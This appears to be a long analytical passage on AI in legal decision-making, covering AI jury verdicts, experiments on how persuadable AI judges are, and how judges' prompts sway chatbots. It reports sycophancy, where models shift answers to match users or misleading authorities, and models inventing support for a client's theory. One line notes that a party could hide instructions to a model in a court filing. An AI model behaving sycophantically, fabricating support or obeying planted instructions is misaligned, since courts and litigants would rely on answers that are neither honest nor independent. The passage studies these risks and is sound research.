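If one juror learns the AI's conclusion and keeps it to herself, the chance of a majority for conviction changes by about 2 percentage points, but if she shares it with all the other jurors, it changes by about 28. A jury of twelve normally protects a defendant because the jurors' individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but that doesn't work if they have all read the same mistake. The effect would be much smaller in a clear case, and the 10-point change in each juror's chance of voting to convict is only an assumption.

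The calculation supports the English decision to make sharing a separate offence. It also suggests that a court could do more harm by officially giving every juror a wrong AI determination than a single juror could by breaking the rules.

### Two Japanese experiments

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments on whether jurors would give such a determination much weight. The experiments were run in Japan, where lay and professional judges decide guilt and sentence together. The researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited 1,735 people for the first experiment and 1,731 for the second, with an average age of about 48 in both.

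Participants in the first experiment read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. Half read that she did it to escape his regular violence, and the other half read that he had a chronic illness and she was fed up with him. In the second experiment, the defendant had killed his mother, who had terminal cancer. Participants then chose a number on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

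Before choosing, every participant saw conflicting recommendations from a human judge and an AI. Half saw the judge recommend prison and the AI recommend a suspended sentence, and the other half saw the reverse. The experimenters described the judge as very experienced and the AI as having learned from a great deal of case law, and said both had the same information about the defendant.

Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because people tend to think AI can't understand feelings. They found no such preference in either experiment. Participants were more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, but it made no detectable difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended leniency.

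It would be a mistake to conclude that the AI didn't influence anyone. Write b for the average score without any recommendation, J for how far the judge's recommendation moves it and A for how far the AI's does. If each recommendation moves people equally far in either direction, the averages are

judge recommends prison, AI recommends suspension: b + J − A

AI recommends prison, judge recommends suspension: b − J + A

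The difference between them is 2(J − A). It is zero whenever the two recommendations have equal effects, whether each moves people by two points or not at all. The experiments can therefore compare the AI's influence with the judge's, but they can't measure how large either is. To measure that, some participants would have to see only one recommendation, or none.

If participants did rely on the recommendations, they gave an AI of unknown accuracy as much weight as an experienced judge, which would amount to prejudice if the AI was much less accurate. Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a robbery and killing in which lay people deferred to both human experts and an AI on the sentence, though more to the experts in some of the more serious decisions. This suggests that the AI has some influence.

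The experiments could also have missed a small preference for one source. Watamura and colleagues planned for 1,200 usable responses, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. More importantly, the participants decided alone after reading a short description, and they chose a sentence for someone who had already killed, whereas jurors in most American trials decide guilt and leave the sentence to the judge. The experiments don't show how a jury would respond to an AI's opinion on whether the defendant committed the crime.

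### Three chatbots acquit

A mock trial at the University of North Carolina gives some idea of what a jury would see if courts published an AI verdict. On 24 October 2025, law students presented a robbery case to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which received the testimony and arguments as text. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the trial, based it on a juvenile case in which he had represented the defendant.

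The defendant, a Black 17-year-old called Henry Justus in the simulation, had stood behind a white student while someone else demanded the student's money. The student said he might have run away if Justus hadn't been there. Justus testified he had known nothing about the robbery. The jury had to decide whether Justus had shared the robber's intent or merely been present.

According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT's first response leaned towards conviction, Claude's favoured acquittal, and Grok described itself as "torn". Each model then received the others' responses, and over several rounds all three settled on not guilty. This took nearly 13 minutes, Cade reports in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. In the real case, the judge convicted quickly and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

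Nobody knows which result was right. The chatbots and the judge also decided slightly different cases, because the students' performances were unscripted and the chatbots couldn't see or hear them. Kennedy thinks human decision-makers would often convict in this case, but he was the defence lawyer who lost it.

If a real jury in such a case learned that three AI systems had unanimously acquitted, jurors might think the systems had reached that verdict independently, although only one of the three had clearly favoured acquittal at the start. ChatGPT voted after processing the other models' arguments, so its vote adds less than a separate one would. Jurors who saw only the first round would learn that the models disagreed.

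The full transcript would be more informative, but it could also narrow the jury's discussion. In *From Brainstorming to Juror* (UNC School of Law, 2025), law student Eli Lynn writes that the chatbots kept returning to the difference between mere presence and helping with the crime. They seemed to ignore whether Justus knew the other people involved, which could have supported an inference about his intent. Jurors who started from the transcript might overlook the same question, much as a judge who starts from an AI draft might miss what it leaves out.

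A confidence score might not help. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher at the university, noticed that the models gave scores of around 0.55 while describing themselves as undecided. If 0.55 means a 55 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, the verdict has to be not guilty, because that falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A juror might instead read the number as a slight lean towards conviction.

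The AI's verdict might also change if someone ran the trial again. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* quotes 2025 research by Schweitzer and Salerno, who tested AI "mock jurors" on two cases. The predictions differed widely from human decisions, and also varied widely between models and even within the same model. A court that published the result of a single run would give the jury a verdict partly due to chance.

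In this example the AI verdict would favour the defendant, so the prosecution would have cause to complain. But American prosecutors generally can't appeal against a jury's acquittal, even if they later discover that an AI's mistake caused it.

### AI output as evidence

A party can also offer AI output openly as part of its case. The other side can then ask the judge to exclude it, and can cross-examine the expert who relied on it about what they typed in and how they checked the result. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) describes a New York product liability case in which a federal court let an expert testify although he had used ChatGPT to confirm his proposal for a safer design.

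Another New York judge, Jonathan Schopf, was more sceptical of an expert who used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check a financial calculation. According to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, he asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should always verify them. A chatbot's description of its own reliability is weak evidence, but Schopf's question at least raised the issue of reliability openly.

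Both examples involve a human expert whom the lawyers can question. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without such an expert. The judge could admit it only if it met the standard that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony: it must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

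Rule 707 is not in force. The federal judiciary took public comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. A new rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, and from the Supreme Court. Congress then has at least seven months to block it. Under this procedure, Rule 707 couldn't take effect before December 2027. It would apply only in federal courts, and most American jury trials take place in state courts.

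The rule would be more useful for an AI analysis of a video or a blood sample than for an AI's view of the verdict. In federal criminal trials, Rule 704(b) already bars expert witnesses from telling jurors whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires, which was the disputed question in the North Carolina mock trial. It would be odd to let a machine answer that question when a human expert isn't allowed to.

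When a judge admits an AI's output as evidence, jurors may still anchor on its conclusion even if cross-examination exposes an error. Rule 403 lets judges exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. To apply that test well, a judge would need to know how strongly an AI's conclusion influences jurors, which the Japanese experiments weren't designed to measure.

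## AI judges swayed by the stronger advocate

An AI system that has read both sides' arguments may reach its conclusion because one side argued better. Judges and jurors who give weight to that conclusion usually do so because they take it for an independent view of the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how often the better argument sways the AI.

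A judge has to hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless unless it can change her mind, but she also has to reach her own decision rather than agree with whoever speaks best. Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant under an ambiguous clause in the lease. If the landlord's lawyer points out a statute the judge had overlooked, that should influence her, but a familiar point made in better prose should not. Persuadability is how much a decision-maker's results on the same cases depend on who argues a side. A judge with no persuadability would be ignoring the parties, and one with a great deal would be deciding cases by which side had the better lawyer.

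### Four advocates and twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted cases that could reasonably go either way, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five each came from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Because none of the cases has an agreed right answer, the experiment can show what changed an AI judge's decision but not whether the decision was correct.

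Four language models acted as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Early tests had suggested that some were more persuasive than others. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200.

In each trial, an AI judge received the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and then named the winner. The 20 judge configurations included large commercial models, small cheap ones and open-weight models, which a court could run on its own computers. Some configurations used the same model with more or less reasoning before it answered. Together they made 24,000 decisions.

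The researchers paired the arguments at random, so each advocate was equally likely to get the better side of a case. If the judges had ignored the quality of the arguments, every advocate would have won about half the time. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this as

p = |m1 − m2| / 2n

where m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is |75 − 25|/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

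Doubling p gives a rough minimum for the share of trials in which swapping the advocates would have changed the winner. Suppose in half the cases the better advocate wins whichever side it argues, and in the other half the same party wins whoever argues for it. The better advocate wins all of the first half and, because it gets the favoured party half the time, 50 per cent of the second. It therefore wins 75 per cent overall, so a p of 0.25 means at least half of the cases depended on who argued them.

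All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Averaged over all six pairs of advocates, the more successful advocate in each pair won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. The highest figure came with DeepSeek-chat, an open-weight model, as judge. The large commercial models were less easily swayed, but still sided with the strongest advocate over the weakest in 66 to 79 per cent of trials. By the doubling rule, the outcome depended on who was arguing in at least three in ten of those trials, and in nearly six in ten for one model.

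The averages slightly overstate the effect. The formula counts a departure from 50 per cent in either direction, and each pair of advocates met only about 100 times before each judge in each version of the experiment. A judge who ignored the arguments would therefore score about 0.04 by chance, which looks like a 54 per cent win rate. The cases were also unusually hard. In a routine dispute, the law and facts often clearly favour one side, and a better advocate should then make less difference.

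### What a low score can mean

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score of the 20 judges, 0.08, on its minimal reasoning setting. A judge can score low because it holds to its own view of the law. It can also score low because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, so it picks winners more or less at random and each advocate wins about half the time. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-5-nano was the most independent judge.

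To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide the cases with no arguments. They then gave it the same facts with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected. They also repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the sides in the opposite order. The table shows five of the judges, with average scores from the version in which the advocates worked from the facts alone.

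| AI judge | Average p | Changed its answer after a one-sided argument | Named a different winner when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 58% |

(Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up tests, so the last two figures in its row are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first three rows show each model's higher reasoning setting.)

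On average p alone, GPT-5-nano looks like the three large commercial models. The other columns show that it accepted almost any argument presented alone, and that when it was given two arguments, its answer often depended on which came first. The large commercial models seem to have had initial positions that the arguments mostly did not change. DeepSeek-chat could apparently distinguish better arguments from worse ones, but arguments changed its answers very easily. A court that looked only for a low persuadability score could choose the worst of the five models.

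Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its answer more often when the opposing argument came as a user's reply to that answer, in 55 per cent of trials compared with 11 per cent otherwise. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. The problem largely disappears with two opposing parties, because there is no single user to agree with.

### The order of the arguments

Across the 20 judges, reversing the order in which they read the two sides changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, although order has no bearing on who should win. Three judges significantly favoured the side they read first and five the side they read second. The other twelve showed no consistent preference, but their answers still changed in many cases.

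Some of these changes were probably the usual variation between runs. Suttle and Lillis checked how often each model gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments, which was 89 per cent of the time for GPT-5.1 on its lower reasoning setting. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt would disagree between 11 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on whether the inconsistency was concentrated in a few cases. Reversing the order changed the winner in 14 per cent of trials, which is within that range, so it may have had no effect on this model. It may also have had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

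The effect is much clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its higher reasoning setting, it gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most 6 per cent of cases. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its answer in 18 per cent. Running each prompt twice with the arguments in the same order would have been a better control.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the main experiment randomised the order. This doesn't undermine the persuadability scores, because the advocates were still randomly assigned to parties.

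### Better law or better prose

High persuadability would be less worrying if advocates had won by finding better legal points, as a lawyer in the eviction case would by finding the overlooked statute. Suttle and Lillis looked for evidence of this in several ways and found signs that legal content had some effect, but they couldn't say how much.

In one version of the experiment, the advocates received a summary of the arguments the lawyers made in the real appeal. If weak advocates lost because they missed good points, the summary should have reduced their disadvantage. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the declines was statistically significant.

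A more direct test set an advocate against itself, with only one side given the summary. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, taking between 51 and 68 per cent of trials. Suttle and Lillis calculate that this result would be very unlikely by chance, but they treat the comparisons as independent, even though these involved only two advocates arguing the same 15 cases. The summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if GPT-4o, the weaker model, had been missing legal points.

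The judges were also usually easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that the judges were assessing legal substance, because language models tend to have more knowledge of American law. This is weak evidence because there were only five cases from each country, and the American ones may have been more arguable.

They then sorted the arguments by type. Across all the judges, submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, built its case on the law's purpose much less often than the others did. But an advocate may turn to the law's purpose because the wording doesn't support its side, so those submissions may have done worse because their positions were weak.

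Some preferences are harder to defend because they have no obvious connection with the law. The open-weight Qwen models favoured the side that made more separate arguments, by as much as 59 to 41, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair were for the same side of a case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges had. But neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. One graduate rated Gemini 3 Pro well below the rest, choosing its argument in only 33 per cent of its comparisons.

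This matters because in the main experiment the "stronger" advocate means the one that won more often. If human experts had ranked all four advocates as the AI judges did, we could be more confident that the judges were responding to quality. The graduates' ratings cast some doubt on that but don't settle it, because the two graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Practising judges might agree more often.

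### Tests on newer models

The judges in this experiment were 2025 models. Newer models may be harder to sway, since the large models resisted one-sided arguments much better than the small ones. But parties can use newer models too, and p depends on the gap between the advocates as well as on the judge. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models as both judges and advocates.

In the closest later test, Cho-Ying Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), 20 models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each juror gave a verdict with and without a statement in which the defendant explained himself or appealed for sympathy. Depending on the model, the statement left 68 to 86 per cent of verdicts unchanged. For 15 of the 20 models, it made verdicts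 harsher on average.

These jurors seem much steadier than DeepSeek-chat was when given a one-sided argument. But a defendant's plea is different from a legal argument, and jurors may see it as self-serving. Wu also didn't compare good statements with bad ones, so the results don't show whether a better-written statement would have helped the defendant more.

In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) strengthened one party at a time in simulated Chinese civil trials. But they scored each judgment by how closely it matched the real one, so the scores don't show whether the stronger party won more often.

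In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges benefit from hearing two equally skilled sides. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, one arguing for a true claim about science or technology and the other for a false one. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 chose the true claim 85 per cent of the time before the debate and 90 per cent after it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though chance could explain the drop. Equalising the advocates therefore removes one source of unfairness but doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will use their arguments well.

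### Whether human judges are harder to sway

One objection is that good advocates win more often before human judges too, or clients wouldn't pay so much for them. If human judges are just as persuadable, replacing them with an AI system, or having one advise them, wouldn't make the problem worse. In *Judge Dread?* (2026), Suttle accepts that nobody knows how the models compare with human judges, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

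Lay people offer a rough comparison with AI judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to solve a detective mystery after reading two AI advocates accuse different suspects. In most of the debates, one advocate used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted choices towards that advocate by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

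Their measure is calculated the same way as p, so the lay judges score about 0.09, near the bottom of the AI judges' range. But the studies differ too much to show that people are harder to sway. Liu and colleagues changed only how one advocate presented its case, whereas Suttle and Lillis compared advocates of different ability. The people were also solving puzzles rather than deciding points of law. On the other hand, the researchers kept only tricks that had already changed at least one AI model's answer, which could have made the human figure higher than ordinary rhetoric would.

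The order of the arguments seemed to affect people as well. They identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the advocate accusing him spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which that advocate spoke first may have been easier.

The nearest evidence on professional judges comes from a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges decided. When Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, the model followed precedent closely and was less influenced by sympathy for the defendant than the judges had been. An AI may therefore resist some kinds of persuasion that affect a human judge. But *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that language models, though less influenced than people by a person's prestige, showed a stronger tendency to regard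 victims as more moral. Neither result shows how much a better-written legal argument would influence a judge.

To settle the question, researchers could give practising judges the same facts and randomly paired arguments as the AI judges, then calculate p for both. If AI judges sided with the strongest advocate over the weakest in 73 per cent of trials and human judges did so in 60 per cent, about 200 decisions from each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Twenty human judges could each decide ten cases to reach that number, provided the cases came from their own jurisdiction and they didn't already know the results. Some trials should include only the facts, to show what the judges would have decided without advocacy.

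Even this experiment would cover only short written arguments. In a real hearing, a judge can question a lawyer until a weak point becomes obvious. That might make the judge harder to persuade, but a skilled lawyer might also handle the questions better.

Even if human and AI judges scored the same, an AI judge would be less safe because lawyers can practice on it. A lawyer who knows which language model a court uses can test dozens of drafts on it and file the one that wins most often, but she can't rehearse in front of the human judge who will hear her case. She might learn to make more points to a Qwen model and fewer to Gemini 3 Pro. The advocates in the experiment couldn't do this, so its results may understate what a well-funded party could achieve.

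### Unequal advocates and a fair hearing

A persuadable judge is most likely to hurt people who can't afford good advocacy. Suppose 100 tenants have cases exactly as strong as their landlords'. With equally good advocates on both sides, about 50 tenants should win. If the landlords have the better advocates and the AI judge has a p of 0.10, about 40 will win. At a p of 0.40, which is close to DeepSeek-chat's score when the strongest advocate met the weakest, only ten will win.

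Every tenant in this example would have had a chance to put her case, which satisfies the rule that a court must listen to both sides, but many of those who lost would have lost because the landlord had the better advocate. The disadvantage could be greater in practice, because the AI advocates all worked from the same facts, while a good lawyer also finds documents, chooses witnesses and hides weak points.

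Cheap AI drafting might reduce this inequality. In 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate, according to Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026). Moskovitz (2026), in *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, partly disagrees, because he thinks AI can write well-organised appeal briefs but experienced lawyers are still better at persuasion and strategy. Even if he is right, a tenant who would otherwise have to write her own submission could gain a lot.

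The tenant would gain less if the landlord had a better AI. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally persuasive, so a tenant with one could compete with a landlord who had the other. The widest gap was usually between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released about a year and a half apart. A tenant who used an outdated model could be at a serious disadvantage even though both sides had AI help. If a court relies on an AI judge or adviser, offering every party the same up-to-date drafting tool would be fairer, though this wouldn't help someone who doesn't know which facts to enter.

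When a tenant has no help, the judge hears only one competent argument. Carro and colleagues found that this can remove the benefit of hearing arguments. After reading a debate between equal advocates, non-experts chose the true claim 58 per cent of the time, up from 41 per cent beforehand. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer and they could question it.

The same inequality can affect a human judge who uses AI only as an adviser. Suppose she finds the landlord's brief in the eviction case more convincing, then gives the same briefs to a language model, which also favors the landlord. The model's answer adds little evidence that she is right, because the same good writing may have influenced both her view and the model's answer.

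According to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, the British government plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants for research and case analysis. Suttle told the website that such a tool shapes a decision even if it doesn't make one, particularly when the judge is short of time. He and Lillis want anyone who evaluates a legal AI tool to measure its persuadability and disclose the result, though they don't argue for keeping AI out of courts. The court would also need to know how the model responds to a one-sided argument and how often it changes its answer when the two sides swap places, because GPT-5-nano would pass a test based on a single score.

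## Judges' questions and leanings that shape a chatbot's answer

Judges, like advocates, can influence an AI's answer. A judge chooses the question and which facts to include, and she may mention what she already thinks. If this biases the answer towards her own view and she then treats it as a second opinion, she becomes more confident without having learned anything.

### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

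In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, published his exact questions to chatbots and their answers in two separate opinions. The first was in the Eleventh Circuit case *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a child was hurt, and he and his insurer disagreed about whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his policy.

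Newsom had mixed impressions before he asked the chatbot. He hadn't found a clear test in dictionaries. The work in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, though he couldn't say why. But he also thought ordinary people might well use "landscaping" for more than work with plants, and for work with a practical purpose, such as the regrading he had once done in his own yard.

One of Newsom's law clerks asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It described altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave paths, fences and water features as examples. This matched Newsom's broad understanding of the word. He didn't want to accept the definition for that reason alone, so he also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it could be considered part of landscaping, and Google's Bard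 answered that it depended on the definition.

None of this affected the result, because Snell had told the insurer that his work didn't include building recreational equipment. Newsom later thought the second question might have been a mistake, because in his view a chatbot, like a dictionary, is better at showing how people use a word than at applying it to particular facts. The question was also mildly leading, because it offered one category and asked whether the trampoline fitted. ChatGPT might equally have agreed that the job was "playground equipment construction", a description from the insurer's application form.

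The second case was *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and his sentence included an increase for having "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom thought the phrase didn't cover pointing a gun, though precedent required him to uphold the increase. ChatGPT defined the phrase in terms of physical force or a device, essentially as Newsom had assumed. Rosenbaum, who wrote the court's main opinion, reached a similar reading from dictionaries.

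To avoid relying on an answer just because he agreed with it, Newsom asked Claude the same question twice and got slightly different answers. He noticed that he had asked the second time in the same chat, so the earlier exchange might have influenced the answer. He also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The 30 answers varied in wording, but they consistently required bodily contact or a physical object.

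Newsom kept his own view out of the prompt, which removed the most obvious source of sycophancy, and repeating the query gave him some idea of the random variation. But all 30 runs used the same wording, so they couldn't reveal a framing effect. He didn't ask whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier physically restrains her, a question closer to the one the court had to decide. The answers might have supported his reading less. He acknowledges that other researchers ask about the facts of the case, and says he is open to a better question.

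Newsom's main argument for using chatbots is that they learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, so their answers should reflect how people use words. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the idea that such answers are empirical evidence that can make judging more objective. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), three models' answers to questions of interpretation were about 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, while a typical individual's were 21 to 23 points from it. These figures partly support both sides. The models were about as close to the average as a typical person, but a tool that captured ordinary usage should come much closer than one person picked at random.

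### Leading questions and stated leanings

*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a completely different interpretation of a legal text. The models' judgments also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions that the US Supreme Court had decided in its recent abortion and university admissions cases. The two models were consistent with each other, but their answers depended heavily on the prompt. Both also reversed their answers in every case when given standard counterarguments. Coan and Surden conclude that a judge can't avoid making a value judgment by handing the question to an AI, because deciding how to ask it requires one.

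A question can also contain a false premise. A judge might ask which of a witness's lies matters most when nobody has established that the witness lied. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reports that models frequently gave plausible answers to legal questions built on false premises. Those were early models, and newer ones may challenge such questions more often.

*SWAY* (2026) measures the effect of a nudge by comparing prompts that lean towards a view with prompts that lean away from it. A positive score means the model agreed with the view more when the prompt leaned towards it. On questions about whether someone had behaved badly, all six models had positive average scores, from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral. On open-ended debate questions, Claude Haiku had a slightly negative average because it tended to shift away from the views of users who sounded very sure. So a judge who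 discounts every agreeable answer as sycophantic would be wrong about some models.

The effect can grow as a conversation continues. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) analysed 300 conversations with 13 models, in some of which the user took a side. When that user asked directly for the model's opinion, the share of answers matching the user's side rose from 22 to 71 per cent over the conversation. Some of that rise came from the models becoming more willing to take any side, which isn't sycophancy. With a neutral user, they often declined to take a side at first, but by the fourth turn they took one 96 per cent of the time. If users were evenly split, a model that always took a side but ignored the user's view would match about half of them. On that assumption, the sycophancy at the end is closer to 20 points than to the full rise of about 50.

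Models also seem more critical of a person when they aren't talking to that person. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models read posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Models that judged the writer to be in the wrong in an independent evaluation often avoided that judgment when replying to the writer. Similarly, a judge who pastes in her draft reasons and asks whether they are sound may get a kinder review than if she presented them as a stranger's.

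None of these three experiments used legal cases, and a judge differs from an ordinary user because she can truthfully claim expertise. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models yielded more to a claim when its source was supposed to be reliable. If the user believed one thing and an apparently reliable source said another, the models more often sided with the source. "As a judge with 20 years' experience, I find this witness credible" might therefore influence an answer more than the same opinion from an anonymous user.

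The researchers also warn that reducing sycophancy may make models less responsive to context in general, which is a reason not to simply train it away. A model is supposed to change its answer when the prompt contains relevant new information. A court wouldn't want a model to ignore a judge who correctly pointed out that a statute had changed.

Instructions don't always have much effect, though. GPT-4o followed precedent rather than sympathy in the simulated war crimes appeal, and Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the human judges, but none worked. They were trying to change how the model reasoned about cases in general, however, which is probably harder than getting it to agree with a stated view about one case.

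### Suggested sentences, summaries and earlier rulings

A judge who asks a chatbot "Is 24 months reasonable?" may reveal her leaning, and she gives the model an anchor, just as a prosecutor's demand gives one to a judge. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that high or low numbers included in the prompt as hints consistently shifted the answers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the stronger of the models tested.

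The test in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) is closer to sentencing. It adapts the German dice experiment to Jev, an AI decision model, which chooses a sentence between 3 and 9 months for shoplifting. The case stays the same except for an added line giving the sum of two dice, which ranges from 2 to 12. This is a clean test of an irrelevant anchor, but a model could reasonably take a judge's suggested sentence as information about local practice.

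Suppose a model given the same case file recommends an average of 14 months when a judge suggests 12, and 20 months when she suggests 24. The recommendations differ by 6 months, half the 12-month difference between the suggestions, which is about the same proportion as with the dice and the German lawyers. A judge who moved from 24 months to 20 on the model's advice would think the advice had moderated her sentence, although the model might have recommended a much shorter one without her suggestion.

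A summary that contains no opinion can still bias a chatbot's answer. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models that act as lawyers in a consultation, and compares their advice with both the court record and the client's account. The models sometimes based their analysis on the client's version of events, or invented support for a theory that favoured the client. A judge who summarises a file may omit facts that don't fit her first impression, and the model can't take those facts into account.

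*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) provides some indirect evidence of this from real cases. The researchers took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 model summarise each in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 chose the same winner 79 per cent of the time, but each agreed with the actual court in only 53 or 54 per cent of its answers. The researchers suggest that the models may have agreed with each other more often because the summaries favoured one side, although they had told o1 to present both sides with equal strength. They also suggest that similar training may explain it. If a summary can favour one side even when its writer is trying to be neutral, a judge who already leans one way could easily write one that favours that side more.

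A chatbot might answer a judge differently if she quotes a defendant's own words instead of paraphrasing them. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappala and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models were more likely to convict defendants who spoke African American English than those who spoke standard American English. A party could also hide instructions to the model in a filing, and a judge who uploaded the filing would unknowingly pass them on.

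Mentioning an earlier ruling is harder to assess, because courts must often follow one, and a binding precedent should affect the answer. But if the judge has to decide a point afresh, "the trial judge rejected this argument" is little help in working out who should win. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers asked models to evaluate material after seeing a label that suggested the result. When the labels looked credible but carried no information, three of the models followed them almost every time. These were small models, and they were not deciding legal cases. The influence fell when the researchers made the models commit to the evidence for their judgments, though it didn't disappear in every model.

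*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests how misleading authorities affect models' answers to legal questions. Accuracy fell from 35.7 to 14.8 per cent as researchers added more misleading material. On medical questions it fell less, from 65.2 to 50.5 per cent. The larger models gained more from correct authorities but were also more easily misled by false ones. The models came from different companies, so size may not be the whole explanation. Still, a court shouldn't assume that a more powerful model would protect it from a judge's mistaken summary of an earlier decision.

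People also influence a model before anyone asks it a question, because it is trained on text that people wrote. Sun and colleagues gave three models a sexual assault case that other researchers had tested on human mock jurors. Across 2,304 responses, the models were harsher towards white defendants and those facing several allegations, as the human jurors had been. But the models returned guilty verdicts only 21 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for the humans, so they hadn't simply copied human decisions.

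### Separating a leaning from random variation

If a judge adds her opinion to a prompt and the answer changes, the opinion may not be the cause. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each of their 500 questions to each model 20 times, with identical wording and with settings chosen to minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. The o1 model, whose randomness they couldn't turn down, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the same considerations.

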